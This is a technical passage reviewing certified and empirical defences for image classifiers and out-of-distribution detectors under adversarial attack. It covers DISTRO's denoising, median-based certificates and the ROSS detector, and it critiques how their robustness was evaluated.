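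Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so some systems remove the noise first. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the usual steps: add noise, remove it with a pre-trained diffusion model and classify the result. DISTRO, Franco and colleagues' method, puts such a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 rose from 2.7% to 73.3%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The smoothed classifier had a certificate on 82.8% of test images at $\sigma = 0.12$, but this figure includes any certified radius above zero.

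For detection, DISTRO raised the average attacked AUROC from 0.642 to 0.832, while the guaranteed AUROC for per-pixel changes stayed at about 0.595. Part of the measured gain may come from a weaker attack, because the random noise makes gradients less reliable.

Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" AUROC of 0.890 for Euclidean changes, but the AUROC under attack could be lower. Their theorem gives no bound when $p$ is 0.5 or less, yet they assign such images a score of zero. They also use upper limits for the in-distribution scores, but a worst-case comparison needs the actual scores or lower limits.

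### Medians, and what ROSS measures

The energy score has no fixed maximum, so a few extreme values can shift its average a long way, which makes bounds on the average poor. Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. The share of noisy copies that score below some value is an average of zeros and ones, so the bound for averages applies to it. The median score after an attack therefore can't exceed the percentile $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the scores before the attack. With $r = \sigma/2$, this is the 69th percentile. If that percentile of the mailbox's energy scores is 5.6 and the threshold is 7, the detector provably rejects the altered mailbox. Likewise, the median score of an altered stop sign can't fall below the 31st percentile of its original scores.

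In practice the percentiles are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the median but computes no certificate. It makes 25 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ and calculates the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ and the median distance $m$ of the scores from it. With $S_{95}$ as the 95% threshold for the median, the final score is

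$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\right)$$

ROSS gives stable scores a bonus, but only above $S_{95}$, so a proof that the median stays below $S_{95}$ would also hold for ROSS at that threshold. However, 25 copies are enough to certify only very small changes. The highest of the 25 scores is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on only about the 89th percentile. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that certifies changes of about half a brightness step. Certifying 2/255, the smallest budget in the paper's attacks, would take more than 400,000 copies.

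The evidence for ROSS is therefore only empirical. The main attacks run 40 steps of PGD on the underlying score, not on the final one. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS itself, which averages gradients over five noisy copies and has a budget of 4/255. It left the AUROC about three percentage points higher than the main attack did. This suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, because a well-optimised attack on the final score should lower the AUROC at least as much as an attack on a different score. Stoica and colleagues instead take the result as support for their evaluation.

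The noise level determines the balance between performance with and without attacks. These AUROCs are for ROSS with the GEN score on CIFAR-10, under one-sided attacks at 8/255.

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Under both attacks, ROSS with the default noise of 0.1 stays slightly above chance but accepts about 88% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, no version of ROSS has an AUROC above 0.45 under either attack at this budget.
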